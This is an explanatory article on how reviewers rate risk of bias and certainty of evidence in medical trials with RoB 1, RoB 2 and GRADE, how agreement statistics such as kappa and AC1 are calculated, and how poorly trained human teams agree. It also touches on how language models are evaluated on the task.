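# How reliably language models appraise the quality of medical evidence

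## What does an appraiser of medical evidence judge, and how is agreement measured?

Critical appraisal means reading a study of a treatment and judging how far to trust its result. The appraiser rates each study for risk of bias, which is the chance that flaws in its design, conduct or reporting have distorted its result. The appraiser then looks at all the studies of one outcome, such as death or pain, and rates the certainty of evidence, which is how confident one can be in the estimated effect. Guideline panels and health agencies use both ratings when they decide which treatments to recommend. Appraisal takes skilled people a lot of time, and they often disagree about the ratings. Researchers have therefore begun to test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on this task.

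*RoB 2* (Sterne, Savović and colleagues, 2019) defines bias as a systematic deviation from the effect that a large, flawless randomised trial (one that assigns participants to treatments by chance) would have shown. Nobody has run that flawless trial, so nobody can measure the deviation. *The Cochrane Collaboration's tool for assessing risk of bias in randomised trials* (Higgins, Altman and colleagues, 2011) likewise states that one usually cannot know how far biases have affected a particular trial. An appraiser can only look for the conditions under which bias tends to arise and judge whether they were bad enough to matter. The rating therefore concerns a risk, and researchers who test a reviewer or a model have no known correct ratings to compare with.

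### From a clinical question to a guideline

Most appraisal happens inside a systematic review, a study that finds, appraises and combines all research on one question using stated methods. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes such reviews, maintains the most widely used tools for appraising trials. Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021) lists ten steps of a review. The reviewers define the question, plan the eligibility criteria and methods, search for studies, apply the criteria and collect data. They assess risk of bias in the seventh step, just before the analysis.

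*GRADE guidelines*, by Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, describes the next steps. For each outcome that matters to patients, the reviewers combine the eligible studies into a best estimate of the effect, with a confidence interval, and rate the certainty of that estimate. A systematic review ends at this point. A guideline panel then decides which outcomes are critical and takes the lowest certainty rating among them as the overall rating. The panel weighs benefits against harms, considers patients' values and the use of resources, and makes a strong or weak recommendation for or against the treatment.

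A risk-of-bias rating therefore affects patients only through later judgements by other people. It can also change the estimated effect. Higgins, Altman and colleagues prefer that reviewers either restrict the main meta-analysis (the statistical combination of results) to trials at low risk of bias or present the results separately by level of risk. Under the first option, changing a trial's rating from "low" to "high" removes its data from the main meta-analysis.

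### The seven items of RoB 1

Before Cochrane adopted a common tool in 2008, reviewers used a variety of checklists and scales. Sixteen statisticians, epidemiologists and review authors had met in May 2005 to design the tool, and its 2011 revision is now generally known as RoB 1. The designers rejected scales that add up points, because such scores mix how well a trial was reported with how well it was run, and weight the parts in ways that are hard to justify.

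With RoB 1, the reviewer considers seven items. For each, the reviewer writes down the relevant facts, with quotations where possible, and then rates the risk as low, unclear or high. The table shows the items with their ratings for a trial of drug monitoring in people with HIV, as Higgins and colleagues reproduce them from a Cochrane review.

| Item | Type of bias | Rating | Reviewers' reason |
|---|---|---|---|
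| Random sequence generation | Selection | Low | Software produced the list, in blocks of six |
| Allocation concealment | Selection | Unclear | A data centre held the list; no further description |
| Blinding of participants and personnel | Performance | High | Open label |
| Blinding of outcome assessment | Detection | High | Open label |
| Incomplete outcome data | Attrition | Low | Only 5 of 139 participants left out, with reasons |
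| Selective reporting | Reporting | Low | Results given for all planned outcomes |
| Other bias | Other | Unclear | No account of whether physicians followed the monitoring advice |

Allocation concealment and blinding are easy to confuse. Concealment keeps recruiting staff from knowing which treatment the next participant will get until that participant is assigned, so they cannot steer sicker patients into one group. Blinding keeps people from knowing the treatment after assignment, and is often impossible, for instance when a trial compares surgery with tablets.

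A reviewer gives the middle rating, "unclear", when the trial report has too little detail or when the facts are plain but their effect on the result is unknown. For the overall rating, the review team decides which items are key for its question. A trial is at low risk if every key item is low, and at high risk if any key item is high. Two teams can therefore agree on all seven items but disagree on the overall rating because they chose different key items.

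### The five domains of RoB 2

According to Sterne and colleagues, a decade of use showed that reviewers had particular trouble with incomplete data and selective reporting, and were unsure whether an unblinded trial was automatically at high risk of bias. Reviewers also chose "unclear" very often, and studies of their judgements found only moderate reliability. RoB 2, published in 2019, was meant to address these problems with more structure.

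One change is that the reviewer now judges a single result and not the whole trial. Cochrane gives the example of deaths at the end of treatment, which may be at low risk of bias, while deaths at two years in the same trial may be at high risk. Another change is the set of five fixed domains, each a type of bias that the reviewer judges separately. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, set out what each one covers:

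1. **Randomisation process.** Was the sequence random, did staff conceal it, and do differences between the groups at the start suggest that something went wrong?
2. **Deviations from intended interventions.** Did participants or carers know the treatment, did the trial setting lead them to depart from the plan, and did the trialists analyse the groups properly?
3. **Missing outcome data.** How many participants have no result, and could the reason have to do with how they fared?
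4. **Measurement of the outcome.** Was the method suitable and the same in both groups, and could knowledge of the treatment have swayed whoever assessed the outcome?
5. **Selection of the reported result.** Did the trialists follow a plan fixed before they saw the data, or might they have picked this number from several measurements or analyses?

The questions in the second domain depend on which effect the review team wants to estimate, so the team must decide this first. It can choose the effect of *assigning* people to a treatment, whether or not they take it, or the effect of *adhering* to it. Policymakers usually need the effect of assignment, while a patient deciding whether to take a drug may care more about the effect of adherence. If two reviewers haven't agreed on which effect to estimate, they may answer different questions about the same trial.

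Within each domain, the reviewer answers signalling questions, which are fairly factual and inform the judgement. The options are "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" and "no information". "Probably yes" and "probably no" have the same consequences as "yes" and "no", but show that the reviewer had to use judgement.

A reviewer should choose "No information" only if the details are missing and it would be unreasonable to infer them from the circumstances. For example, if an experienced trials unit runs a large trial for a drug regulator and the published paper does not describe how staff concealed the allocation, Higgins and colleagues consider "probably yes" a reasonable answer. Answering even the factual questions in RoB 2 therefore depends on knowing how trials work, and some reviewers know more about this than others.

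### Following one domain to its rating

Missing outcome data is a good example because it has only four questions and a short path through them. *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2019) gives the questions and the rule that turns the answers into a rating.

Question 3.1 is whether data were available for all, or nearly all, of the randomised participants. "Nearly all" means that too few people are missing to make an important difference to the result, whatever happened to them. No fixed percentage counts as "nearly all". The handbook chapter gives the example of a group of 1,000 people in which the trialists know the fate of 900, of whom 18 died (2%). If 20 of the missing 100 also died, the true death rate is 3.8%, almost double. For a continuous outcome, such as blood pressure, data from 95% of participants will often be enough.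 If the answer is "yes", the domain is rated at low risk of bias and the appraiser skips its remaining questions.

If the answer is "no", the reviewer turns to question 3.2 and looks for evidence that the missing data did not bias the result. A sensitivity analysis can provide this evidence if repeating the calculation under different plausible assumptions about the missing participants changes the result little. Filling each gap with the participant's last recorded measurement does not count as evidence. If the evidence is good, the rating is again "low".

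Question 3.3 is whether the absence of data *could* depend on the true outcome. It could if participants might have left because they felt worse or because they had recovered. If data are missing because a measuring device broke down, their absence could not depend on the outcome, and the risk of bias is rated low.

Question 3.4 is whether this is *likely*. It is a reason to answer "yes" if the groups lost different proportions of participants, if they lost them for different reasons, or if the stated reasons point to the outcome, such as "lack of efficacy". The condition being treated can also be a reason. In schizophrenia trials, for example, people whose symptoms persist are known to drop out more often. Another reason is that the trialists' analysis stopped counting participants once they changed treatment.

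| 3.1 Data for nearly all? | 3.2 Evidence of no bias? | 3.3 Could depend on outcome? | 3.4 Likely to? | Proposed rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | – | – | – | Low |
| No / no information | Yes | – | – | Low |
| No / no information | No | No | – | Low |
| No / no information | No | Yes / no information | No | Some concerns |
| No / no information | No | Yes / no information | Yes / no information | High |

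In the table, "yes" includes "probably yes" and "no" includes "probably no". A lack of information counts against a trial in this domain, so a reviewer who finds none for questions 3.3 and 3.4 reaches a judgement of "high". This is not true throughout RoB 2. When a question is meant to detect evidence of a problem, the general guidance treats "no information" as no evidence of that problem.

To answer the first of the four questions, reviewers mostly find numbers in the paper and compare them. They have to use judgment on the last one, because nobody measured the missing outcomes and so the answer can't be looked up. That answer determines whether the rating is "some concerns" or "high", so two reviewers can extract identical facts from a paper and still give ratings one level apart.

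### The overall rating

The reviewer then combines the judgements for the five domains. A result is at low risk of bias overall only if all five domains are low, and at high risk if any domain is high. If no domain is high but at least one has "some concerns", the result is rated "some concerns" overall. It can also be rated high if several domains have "some concerns" that together substantially lower confidence in the result. RoB 2 doesn't define "several", so a result with two such domains may be rated either "some concerns" or high.

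Reviewers may also override the rule's rating, for a domain or overall, if they give reasons. Higgins and colleagues stress in their guidance that the rating should reflect only *material* bias, meaning problems likely to affect the conclusions one can draw.

The overall rating can be no better than the worst domain rating, so a disagreement on any one domain can make the overall ratings differ. Suppose two reviewers agree on each domain 90% of the time, and that their disagreements are independent across domains. They will agree on all five domains for only 59% of results (0.9^5). Their overall ratings may still match in some of the other cases, for instance when each finds a different domain at high risk. But good agreement on single domains does not guarantee good agreement on the overall rating, which is the one review users mostly see.

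### GRADE and the body of evidence

GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation, is the most widely used system for rating the certainty of evidence. More than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, have adopted it. Its four levels are high, moderate, low and very low. Reviewers rate each outcome separately, as Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*. In a review of compression stockings for long flights, for example, certainty was high for symptomless blood clots and low for swelling.

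The starting level is high for evidence from randomised trials and low for evidence from non-randomised studies, because patients who receive a treatment in ordinary care may differ in many ways from those who do not. Reviewers who use ROBINS-I, a tool for non-randomised studies that already covers this problem, may start at high instead, but they will nearly always lower the rating by two levels, to low, for the lack of randomisation.

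Five things can lower the rating:

- **Risk of bias** in the studies.
- **Inconsistency**, when studies find widely different effects and nobody can explain why.
- **Indirectness**, when the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question.
- **Imprecision**, when there are too few patients or events to pin down the effect.
- **Publication bias**, when studies with unwelcome results have probably stayed unpublished.

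A serious problem usually lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two. Three things can raise the rating, almost always for non-randomised studies only: a large effect, a dose-response gradient (more treatment, more effect), and remaining biases that would have worked against the observed finding.

RoB 2 ratings inform the first of the five reasons but don't fully determine it. According to Schünemann and colleagues, "low" means no limitation, "some concerns" can mean either no limitation or a serious one, and "high" can mean a serious or very serious one. Where two readings are possible, the reviewer chooses by considering how large the bias might be and how much of the evidence comes from the weaker trials.

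A simplified version of GRADE appeared in 2025. Its users sort studies into two groups, low and high risk of bias, and then compare the groups. In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) advise rating down the certainty of the evidence in most cases where high-risk studies dominate. When there is substantial evidence from low-risk studies, reviewers should use all the studies and not rate down if the two groups agree, but use only the low-risk studies if the results differ importantly.

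This makes the line between low and high risk important, and review teams draw it in different places. Guyatt and colleagues describe one review that called a trial high-risk after a single bad item, another that required two bad items out of seven, and a third that required three out of eight. They regard a threshold of one or two bad items as reasonable and anything higher as questionable. They doubt that anyone will ever settle on the right threshold, since nobody knows how often a risk of bias turns into actual bias.

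### What a language model receives

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and trained further to follow instructions. To test one on appraisal, researchers normally supply a prompt, the text the model responds to, that contains the trial report and instructions to rate each domain and give reasons. They then compare its ratings with a reference standard, usually a set of judgements made by human reviewers.

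Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026) used a fairly typical set-up in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT-o3 in spring 2025 on 50 randomised trials. For each trial they opened a new chat, so that nothing carried over from the previous one, and uploaded the complete article as a PDF. Their prompt combined the RoB 2 guidance with a template from an earlier study. The model could search the web, for instance for a trial's registry record, the public entry that lists its planned outcomes and methods.

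Small choices in such a prompt can change the task. Gandhi and colleagues instructed the model to rely strictly on reported information and not to extrapolate. This is a sensible guard against invented facts, but it conflicts with the RoB 2 guidance described above, which lets a reviewer infer "probably yes" from the circumstances of a well-run trial. A model that follows the prompt will sometimes answer "no information" where a human reviewer following the guidance would not.

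One practical reason to test language models on this task is that it takes people a long time. In *Reliability and applicability of the revised Cochrane 'Risk of bias' tool*, by Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, four raters using RoB 2 needed an average of 34 minutes per trial for the first 30 trials. A review may include dozens of trials and need ratings for several results from each.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

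The simplest measure of agreement between two raters is A, the share of trials that both rate the same. If they give the same rating to 84 trials out of 100, A is 0.84. When researchers compare answers to signalling questions, Higgins and colleagues recommend counting "yes" and "probably yes" as the same answer, and "no" and "probably no" as the same answer.

Percentage agreement can flatter raters. Two people who each call 90% of trials "low" at random, without reading them, will agree on about 82%. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement A with the agreement E that chance would give:

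κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

E is the sum, across all possible ratings, of the proportion of items the first rater gave that rating multiplied by the proportion the second rater gave it. Complete agreement gives a κ of 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

The correction can produce a low score despite high agreement when most trials fall into one category. In two invented sets of 100 trials, two reviewers rate every trial "low" or "high" and agree on 84 trials in each set. Each reviewer rates 90 trials low in the uneven set and 50 low in the even set.

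| | Uneven set | Even set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say low | 82 | 42 |
| Only the first says low | 8 | 8 |
| Only the second says low | 8 | 8 |
| Both say high | 2 | 42 |
| Observed agreement A | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Chance agreement E for κ | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| **κ** | **0.11** | **0.68** |
| Chance agreement E for AC1 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| **AC1** | **0.80** | **0.68** |

For the uneven set, E is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The reviewers' agreement exceeds chance by 0.02 out of a possible 0.18, so κ is 0.11. For the even set, E is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and κ is 0.34 / 0.50 = 0.68. The reviewers disagree on 16 trials in both sets, yet κ is six times as high for the even set.

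Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different E. The reasoning behind it is that raters guess only on some trials, and that they can hardly be guessing much if nearly all their ratings fall into one category. Let π be the average share of trials that the two raters put in a category, and q the number of categories. Then:

E = [sum over categories of π × (1 − π)] / (q − 1)

In the uneven set, E is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so AC1 is 0.66 / 0.82 = 0.80. In the even set, E is 0.50 and AC1 equals κ.

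The low κ in such cases partly reflects a real weakness in the reviewers' agreement. In the uneven set, 18 trials were rated high-risk by at least one reviewer, but the two agreed on only 2 of them, and chance alone would have given 1. The κ of 0.11 is therefore important for anyone who wants to know whether these two people can find the bad trials. People often describe the low κ as a paradox or an artefact, with some justification, and Gandhi and colleagues chose a statistic of Gwet's for this reason. The 0.80 is more informative for someone who wants to know how often a second opinion would change a rating. A study that reports both statistics, together with the full table of ratings, lets the reader choose.

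When the categories are uneven, a few ratings can also change κ considerably. If the reviewers had agreed on 4 high-risk trials instead of 2, with each still rating 90 as low risk, κ would have been 0.33. Many studies in this field include 50 to 100 trials, so it is worth checking the confidence interval before treating a difference between two kappas as important.

### Three levels and several raters

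RoB 2 has three levels in order, and calling a trial "low" when someone else calls it "high" is a worse disagreement than being one step apart. Plain κ treats the two alike. Weighted kappa gives partial credit. With linear weights, identical ratings count 1, ratings one step apart count 0.5, and "low" against "high" counts 0. For q levels, the weight of a pair that lies d steps apart is:

w = 1 − d / (q − 1)

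Both A and E then become weighted sums, and the formula for κ stays the same. If two reviewers each rate the same 100 trials, calling 50 "low", 35 "some concerns" and 15 "high", and they agree on 70, plain κ is 0.50. If all 30 disagreements are one step apart, weighted κ is 0.60. If 20 of the 30 are between "low" and "high", it is 0.34. Some researchers square the term d / (q − 1), which raises the credit for a one-step disagreement to 0.75. Weighted κ is then 0.72 rather than 0.60 when all 30 disagreements are one step apart, so a weighted κ is hard to interpret without knowing the weights.

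AC2 is the weighted form of AC1. It uses the same weighted A, and its chance term is:

E = T × [sum of π × (1 − π)] / [q × (q − 1)]

T is the sum of all the weights in the table of possible pairs, which is 5 for three levels with linear weights. In the example, AC2 is 0.70 when all disagreements are one step apart and 0.50 when most are extreme.

Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters, such as the four in the study by Minozzi and colleagues. For each trial one works out the share of rater pairs that agree. With n raters, of whom n₁ choose the first rating, n₂ the second and so on, that share is:

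(n₁² + n₂² + … − n) / [n × (n − 1)]

If three of four raters choose "low" and one chooses "some concerns", the share of pairs that agree is (9 + 1 − 4) / 12 = 0.5, or 3 of the 6 pairs. A is the average of this share over all trials. E is the sum of the squares of each rating's overall share, and the kappa formula is the same as before. Fleiss' kappa counts all disagreements equally, however close the ratings are, so it is not directly comparable with a weighted kappa from another study.

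All of these statistics can also measure self-agreement, which is how often one appraiser, human or model, gives the same rating when asked again. None of them shows whether a model is systematically harsher or more lenient than people. To measure that, researchers can score the levels 0, 1 and 2 and take the average difference between the model's scores and people's.

### What "fair" and "substantial" mean

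Researchers usually describe kappa values in words. On the most common scale, values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". Minozzi and colleagues, for instance, called an early overall kappa of 0.27 "fair".

These round-number boundaries have no mathematical basis and are not tied to consequences for patients. The labels also don't depend on which statistic produced the number, so the same 100 pairs of ratings in the uneven set above show "slight" agreement by κ and "substantial" agreement by AC1. A value of 0.4 might be good enough for a tool that flags trials for a second look, but far too low for one that decides alone which trials enter a meta-analysis.

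### Finding the high-risk trials

Another way to score a model is to treat it like a diagnostic test, with "high risk of bias" as the condition to detect. This requires a reference standard that counts as correct. Four quantities follow:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of truly high-risk trials that the model rates high.
- **Specificity** is the share of the other trials that it correctly does not rate high.
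- **Positive predictive value** is the share of its "high" ratings that are correct.
- **Negative predictive value** is the share of its other ratings that are correct.

Suppose 20 of 100 trials are at high risk of bias, and a model flags 14 of them along with 16 others. Its sensitivity is 14/20, or 70%, and its specificity is 64/80, or 80%. Its positive predictive value is only 14/30, or 47%, so more than half of the trials it flags are not at high risk. Its negative predictive value is 64/70, or 91%.

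Predictive values change with the mix of trials even if the model does not. If only 10 of the 100 trials are at high risk and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the model correctly flags 7 trials and wrongly flags 18, so the positive predictive value drops to 28%. A predictive value from a review with many high-risk trials will therefore not apply to a review with few.

Simple accuracy, the share of all ratings that are correct, has the same weakness as percentage agreement. In that second case, a model that never rates a trial high would be right 90% of the time but miss every trial that should be rated high. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, reveals this failure because that model scores only 50%, compared with 75% for the model in the example.

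These measures also require the three levels of RoB 2 to be reduced to two, and "some concerns" can be grouped with either "high" or "low". Gandhi and colleagues ran the analysis both ways, first for "high" against the rest and then for "low" against the rest. A model can do well on one split and badly on the other. They counted a trial as "truly" high-risk if a panel of human reviewers had rated it high, and they describe that rating as expert consensus, not objective truth.

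## How well do trained reviewers agree on the risk of bias of a trial?

Reviewers usually agree more with others on their own team than with reviewers on another team. Most give the same rating to how a trial generated its random sequence, but many differ on missing data, blinding and the overall rating. Researchers often score a language model against the ratings of a single team, so the model can lose points on trials where a second human team would also have lost points.

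### Agreement within a team and between teams

Hartling, Hamm and colleagues (2013), *Testing the Risk of Bias tool showed low reliability between individual reviewers*, measured both kinds of agreement. First, two reviewers independently rated 154 randomised trials with RoB 1. Kappa was 0.79 for sequence generation and between 0.24 and 0.37 for most other items. Then two reviewers at each of four research centres rated the same 30 trials and discussed their differences until they agreed, which gave one set of ratings per centre.

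Agreed ratings did not consistently match better than individual ones, even though discussion removes slips. Kappa between the centres was only 0.60 for sequence generation, and it fell to between 0.05 and 0.09 for blinding, missing data and selective reporting. Allocation concealment (0.37) and "other bias" (0.27) stayed in the range found for individuals. The centres had mostly found the same facts but interpreted the tool differently. In one case, participants knew their treatment but the people assessing the outcome did not. All four pairs of reviewers noted this, but two pairs rated the risk low, one unclear and one high.

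Armijo-Olivo, Ospina and colleagues (2014), in *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, found an even larger gap. A panel of six reviewers, working in pairs, re-rated 109 physical therapy trials from 17 Cochrane reviews without seeing the published ratings. The table gives weighted kappas, first between the members of each pair and then between the panel's agreed ratings and the published ones.

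| RoB 1 item | Within the panel | Panel and Cochrane authors |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence generation | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Allocation concealment | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Blinding of participants and personnel | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Blinding of outcome assessment | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Incomplete outcome data | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Selective reporting | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Other bias | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| **Overall rating** | **0.55** | **0.02** |

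The panel and the Cochrane authors agreed on the overall rating about as often as chance would predict. The Cochrane authors rated 66 trials as having a high risk of bias, while the panel rated 31 that way. The panel rated 45 trials "unclear" that the Cochrane authors had rated "high".

Part of this gap arises because, in 12 of the 17 reviews, the authors did not clearly say which outcome they were rating, so the panel may have rated missing data or blinding for a different one. But allocation concealment is the same for every outcome, and its kappa still dropped from 0.79 to 0.30. The panel applied a strict rule to this item, rating any trial that used envelopes "unclear" unless the article described them as sequentially numbered, opaque and sealed.

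The disagreement extended to whole meta-analyses. For 10 of the 17, the Cochrane ratings implied that most of the evidence was at high risk of bias, while the panel's ratings implied that the risk was unclear.

### The same trial in two Cochrane reviews

When a trial appears in two Cochrane reviews, two teams have rated it as part of their normal work. In *Disagreements in risk of bias assessment for randomised controlled trials* (2019), Bertizzolo, Bossuyt and colleagues searched 2,796 Cochrane reviews published between 2011 and 2014 and found 1,604 trials with at least two sets of ratings. They compared five of the seven RoB 1 items, leaving out selective reporting, which is hard to judge without a trial's protocol, and "other bias", which is too broad to compare.

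Agreement ranged from 57% for incomplete outcome data (770 of 1,348 trials) to 81% for sequence generation (1,193 of 1,466). Of the disagreements on sequence generation, 85% were between "low" and "unclear" risk, and only 3% were between "low" and "high". Teams gave opposite ratings more often for incomplete outcome data, with one rating the risk low and the other high in 190 trials (14% of those compared). These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement.

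Two of the researchers then looked for the causes of disagreement in half of the trials by comparing each team's written reasons and, where necessary, checking the trial report. Differences in interpretation accounted for most disagreements, from 65% of those about sequence generation (88 of 136) to 90% of those about blinding of participants and personnel (56 of 62). In these cases, the teams had essentially the same facts, or one of them had misunderstood what the item covers.

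Differences in the information reviewers had explained 24% of disagreements about sequence generation and 19% of those about allocation concealment, but only 2% to 4% of those about the other items. In four out of five such cases, the extra information came from contact with the trial's authors. Overlooked passages and data-entry mistakes each explained 1% to 6% of disagreements.

Interpretations differed mostly where a trial report was vague or the tool set no threshold. Each row of the table describes one trial that two Cochrane teams rated differently.

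| Item | What the teams noted | One team | Other team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence generation | Randomisation by computer, no further detail | Low | Unclear |
| Allocation concealment | Numbered, sealed envelopes, perhaps not opaque | Low | Unclear |
| Blinding of participants | Impossible with this treatment | Low | High |
| Incomplete outcome data | 25% dropped out on the drug, 35% on placebo | Low | High |

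Teams most often interpreted missing data differently because they accepted different shares of dropouts (57 of 220 trials). They most often differed on sequence generation because the description was incomplete, often just the word "randomised" (73 of 88 trials). Bertizzolo and colleagues suggest clearer instructions for these common cases. They did not examine whether the disagreements would have changed any review's conclusions.

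### Results vary by field

Comparisons within single fields have found very different rates of agreement. *Disagreements in risk of bias assessment for randomized controlled trials* covers 78 hypertension trials from 26 reviews. In *Discrepancies in Risk of Bias Judgments for Randomized Trials of Acupuncture*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues compared ratings of 31 trials and found that 60 of 121 judgements differed. *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* includes a comparison of 74 physical therapy trials. The table compares these results with those from Bertizzolo's team for all topics.

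| Agreement between reviews | All topics | Hypertension | Acupuncture | Physical therapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence generation | 81% | 24% | 68% | 85% |
| Allocation concealment | 74% | 24% | 52% | 90% |
| Blinding of participants and personnel | 71% | 47% | 27%* | κ −0.04 |
| Blinding of outcome assessment | 67% | 95% | 27%* | 70% |
| Incomplete outcome data | 57% | 75% | 63% | 62% |
| Selective reporting | – | 79% | 36% | 67% |

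*Zhang's team treated blinding as one item.

Sequence generation is among the most factual items, so it is surprising that agreement ranges from 24% to 85%. The hypertension figure is based on only 51 trials, and for 30 of them one team chose "unclear" and another "high". A few teams could have produced this pattern by habitually rating randomisation as high-risk when it was poorly described. Agreement in the physical therapy results was also much higher than in Armijo-Olivo's panel in the same field, with a kappa for allocation concealment of 0.82 compared with 0.30. A single percentage for "human agreement" would therefore be misleading.

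The hypertension researchers also reached a different conclusion about causes, most often finding that teams had extracted different information from the same article. Different readings of the same or similar text explained 41% of disagreements on sequence generation and 31% on allocation concealment. The difference in conclusions may be partly due to method, because the hypertension researchers worked from the teams' written reasons, whereas Bertizzolo's team also consulted trial reports. A language model that reads every page carefully could remove disagreements caused by overlooked passages, but it would still have to judge whether a 10% dropout rate is acceptable.

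### Agreement with RoB 2

The signalling questions in RoB 2 were meant to make ratings more consistent. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020), in *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, had four raters with substantial experience of systematic reviews independently apply the tool to one outcome from each of 70 randomly chosen trials. Fleiss' kappa for the overall rating was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24), lower than the early figure of 0.27 above.

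The raters agreed best on the randomisation process (kappa 0.45). Kappa was between 0.22 and 0.30 for missing data, measurement of the outcome and selection of the reported result. For deviations from intended interventions, kappa was 0.21 when the raters judged the effect of adhering to a treatment and 0.04 when they judged the effect of being assigned to it. The raters needed an average of 28 minutes per outcome. They attributed their difficulties to the new terminology, the wording of some signalling questions and their limited knowledge of the medical topics.

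These kappas show that structured questions were not enough to make experienced people agree. But they don't establish that RoB 2 is less reliable than RoB 1, because the earlier studies used different trials and raters, and often weighted kappa instead of Fleiss' kappa.

The 70 trials covered many topics, while a real review team works on one and can prepare for it. Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*, therefore tested the tool within a Cochrane review of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. Four raters began with five trials and agreed less than expected by chance on the overall rating (κ −0.15). *Reliability and applicability of RoB 2* (Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues) reports κ by domain for these five trials, ranging from −0.24 for measurement of the outcome to 0.30 for the randomisation process.

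The team then wrote instructions on how to answer each signalling question for this disease and treatment. The practice round and the writing took about 40 hours.

| | Before instructions | After instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall κ, first five trials | −0.15 | 0.11 |
| Overall κ, other 11 trials | – | 0.42 |
| Mean time per trial | 168.5 minutes | 41 minutes |

The improvement is large, but the instructions may not explain all of it. The raters had also gained practice, no comparison group worked without instructions, and a kappa based on 5 or 11 trials is imprecise. Agreement on the first five trials remained slight, even though the raters had already discussed them at length.

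Other teams have had to write similar rules. *Risk-of-bias assessment using Cochrane's revised tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Crocker, Lam and colleagues, 2023) describes a review of services that help older people stay independent. The team rated 860 results from 113 studies. Each study took an average of 358 minutes of staff time, including two individual assessments and a meeting to agree on the ratings.

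Missing data were particularly hard to judge. Many of the missing participants had died or moved into care homes, so their absence could plausibly depend on their health. The team at first answered "probably yes" to the RoB 2 question about whether this was likely, and so rated nearly every result with missing data at high risk of bias. That seemed wrong for a trial in which, for example, 5.1% of each group had died.

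They therefore set their own limits. They counted "nearly all" data as available if no more than 5% were missing, and always rated the risk as high if more than 45% were missing, a limit they called arbitrary. In between, they chose "some concerns" if the numbers and reasons were similar in both groups, and "high" if the groups differed by 5% or more or if the trialists gave too little detail. Crocker and colleagues nevertheless found the signalling questions helpful overall and asked for more practical guidance.

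### What training changes

Only a controlled experiment can separate the effect of training from that of practice. Da Costa, Beckett and colleagues ran a small one in *Effect of standardized training* (2017). They randomly assigned four doctoral students of physical therapy, who had never assessed risk of bias, to minimal or intensive training, with two in each group.

All four reviewers attended a one-hour lecture. The minimal group also received the general guidance as optional reading. The intensive group received detailed instructions for trials of knee osteoarthritis, rated ten practice trials and discussed their ratings with an experienced assessor. This took about eight hours in all. The two reviewers in each group then rated 56 trials with RoB 1, first individually and then by consensus. Two experienced assessors, one of whom had trained the intensive group, followed the same detailed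 instructions to produce the reference ratings.

| Weighted κ | Within pair, minimal | Within pair, intensive | Pair and experts, minimal | Pair and experts, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence generation | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Allocation concealment | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Blinding of patients | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Blinding of therapists | 0.14 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
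| Blinding of outcome assessors | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Incomplete outcome data | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.62 |

The intensively trained students agreed almost perfectly with each other. They also agreed with the experts more than the other pair did on every item, but the difference was statistically significant only for allocation concealment and incomplete outcome data. The instructions contained clear rules for both items.

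Each group had two students, so a difference in ability could explain some of the results. All four students also guessed correctly which training they had received, which may have discouraged the group with minimal training. The weighting also gave ratings one step apart 80% of full credit, which is generous.

### Why consensus within a team is not enough

For blinding of outcome assessors, the two trained students agreed on every trial (κ 1.00), but their kappa with the experts was only 0.41. All four people had used the same instructions, which the students may have interpreted differently from the experts.

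Discussion between reviewers helps. In the minimal group, the students' individual ratings for blinding of patients barely matched (0.30), but their agreed ratings were close to the experts' (0.81). Discussion can correct misreadings and turn up passages that one reviewer overlooked. But when the trial report is ambiguous, reviewers have to choose a rule, and another team may choose a different one.

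Two of the teams' rules for missing data illustrate this. Armijo-Olivo's panel, using RoB 1, rated the risk low if no more than 20% of participants had dropped out and the trialists had analysed everyone in their assigned group, and high if more than 20% had dropped out. Crocker's team, using RoB 2, chose "some concerns" for balanced losses of between 5% and 45%. The panel could therefore rate a trial with balanced losses of 12% as low risk and one with balanced losses of 25% as high risk, while Crocker's team would rate both as "some concerns".

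Members of each team can apply such rules without disagreeing with each other. But if two teams' rules give different ratings for 30 out of 100 trials, the teams will agree on only 70, however carefully they work. High agreement within a team is therefore weak evidence that outsiders would agree. For example, the two reviewers who used RoB 2 for *The effectiveness of preoperative rehabilitation programmes on postoperative outcomes*, a review about knee surgery, agreed on 83% of domain ratings (κ 0.73). That is far higher than the agreement among the four raters in the 2020 study, but we can't tell from it how a second team would have rated the same trials.

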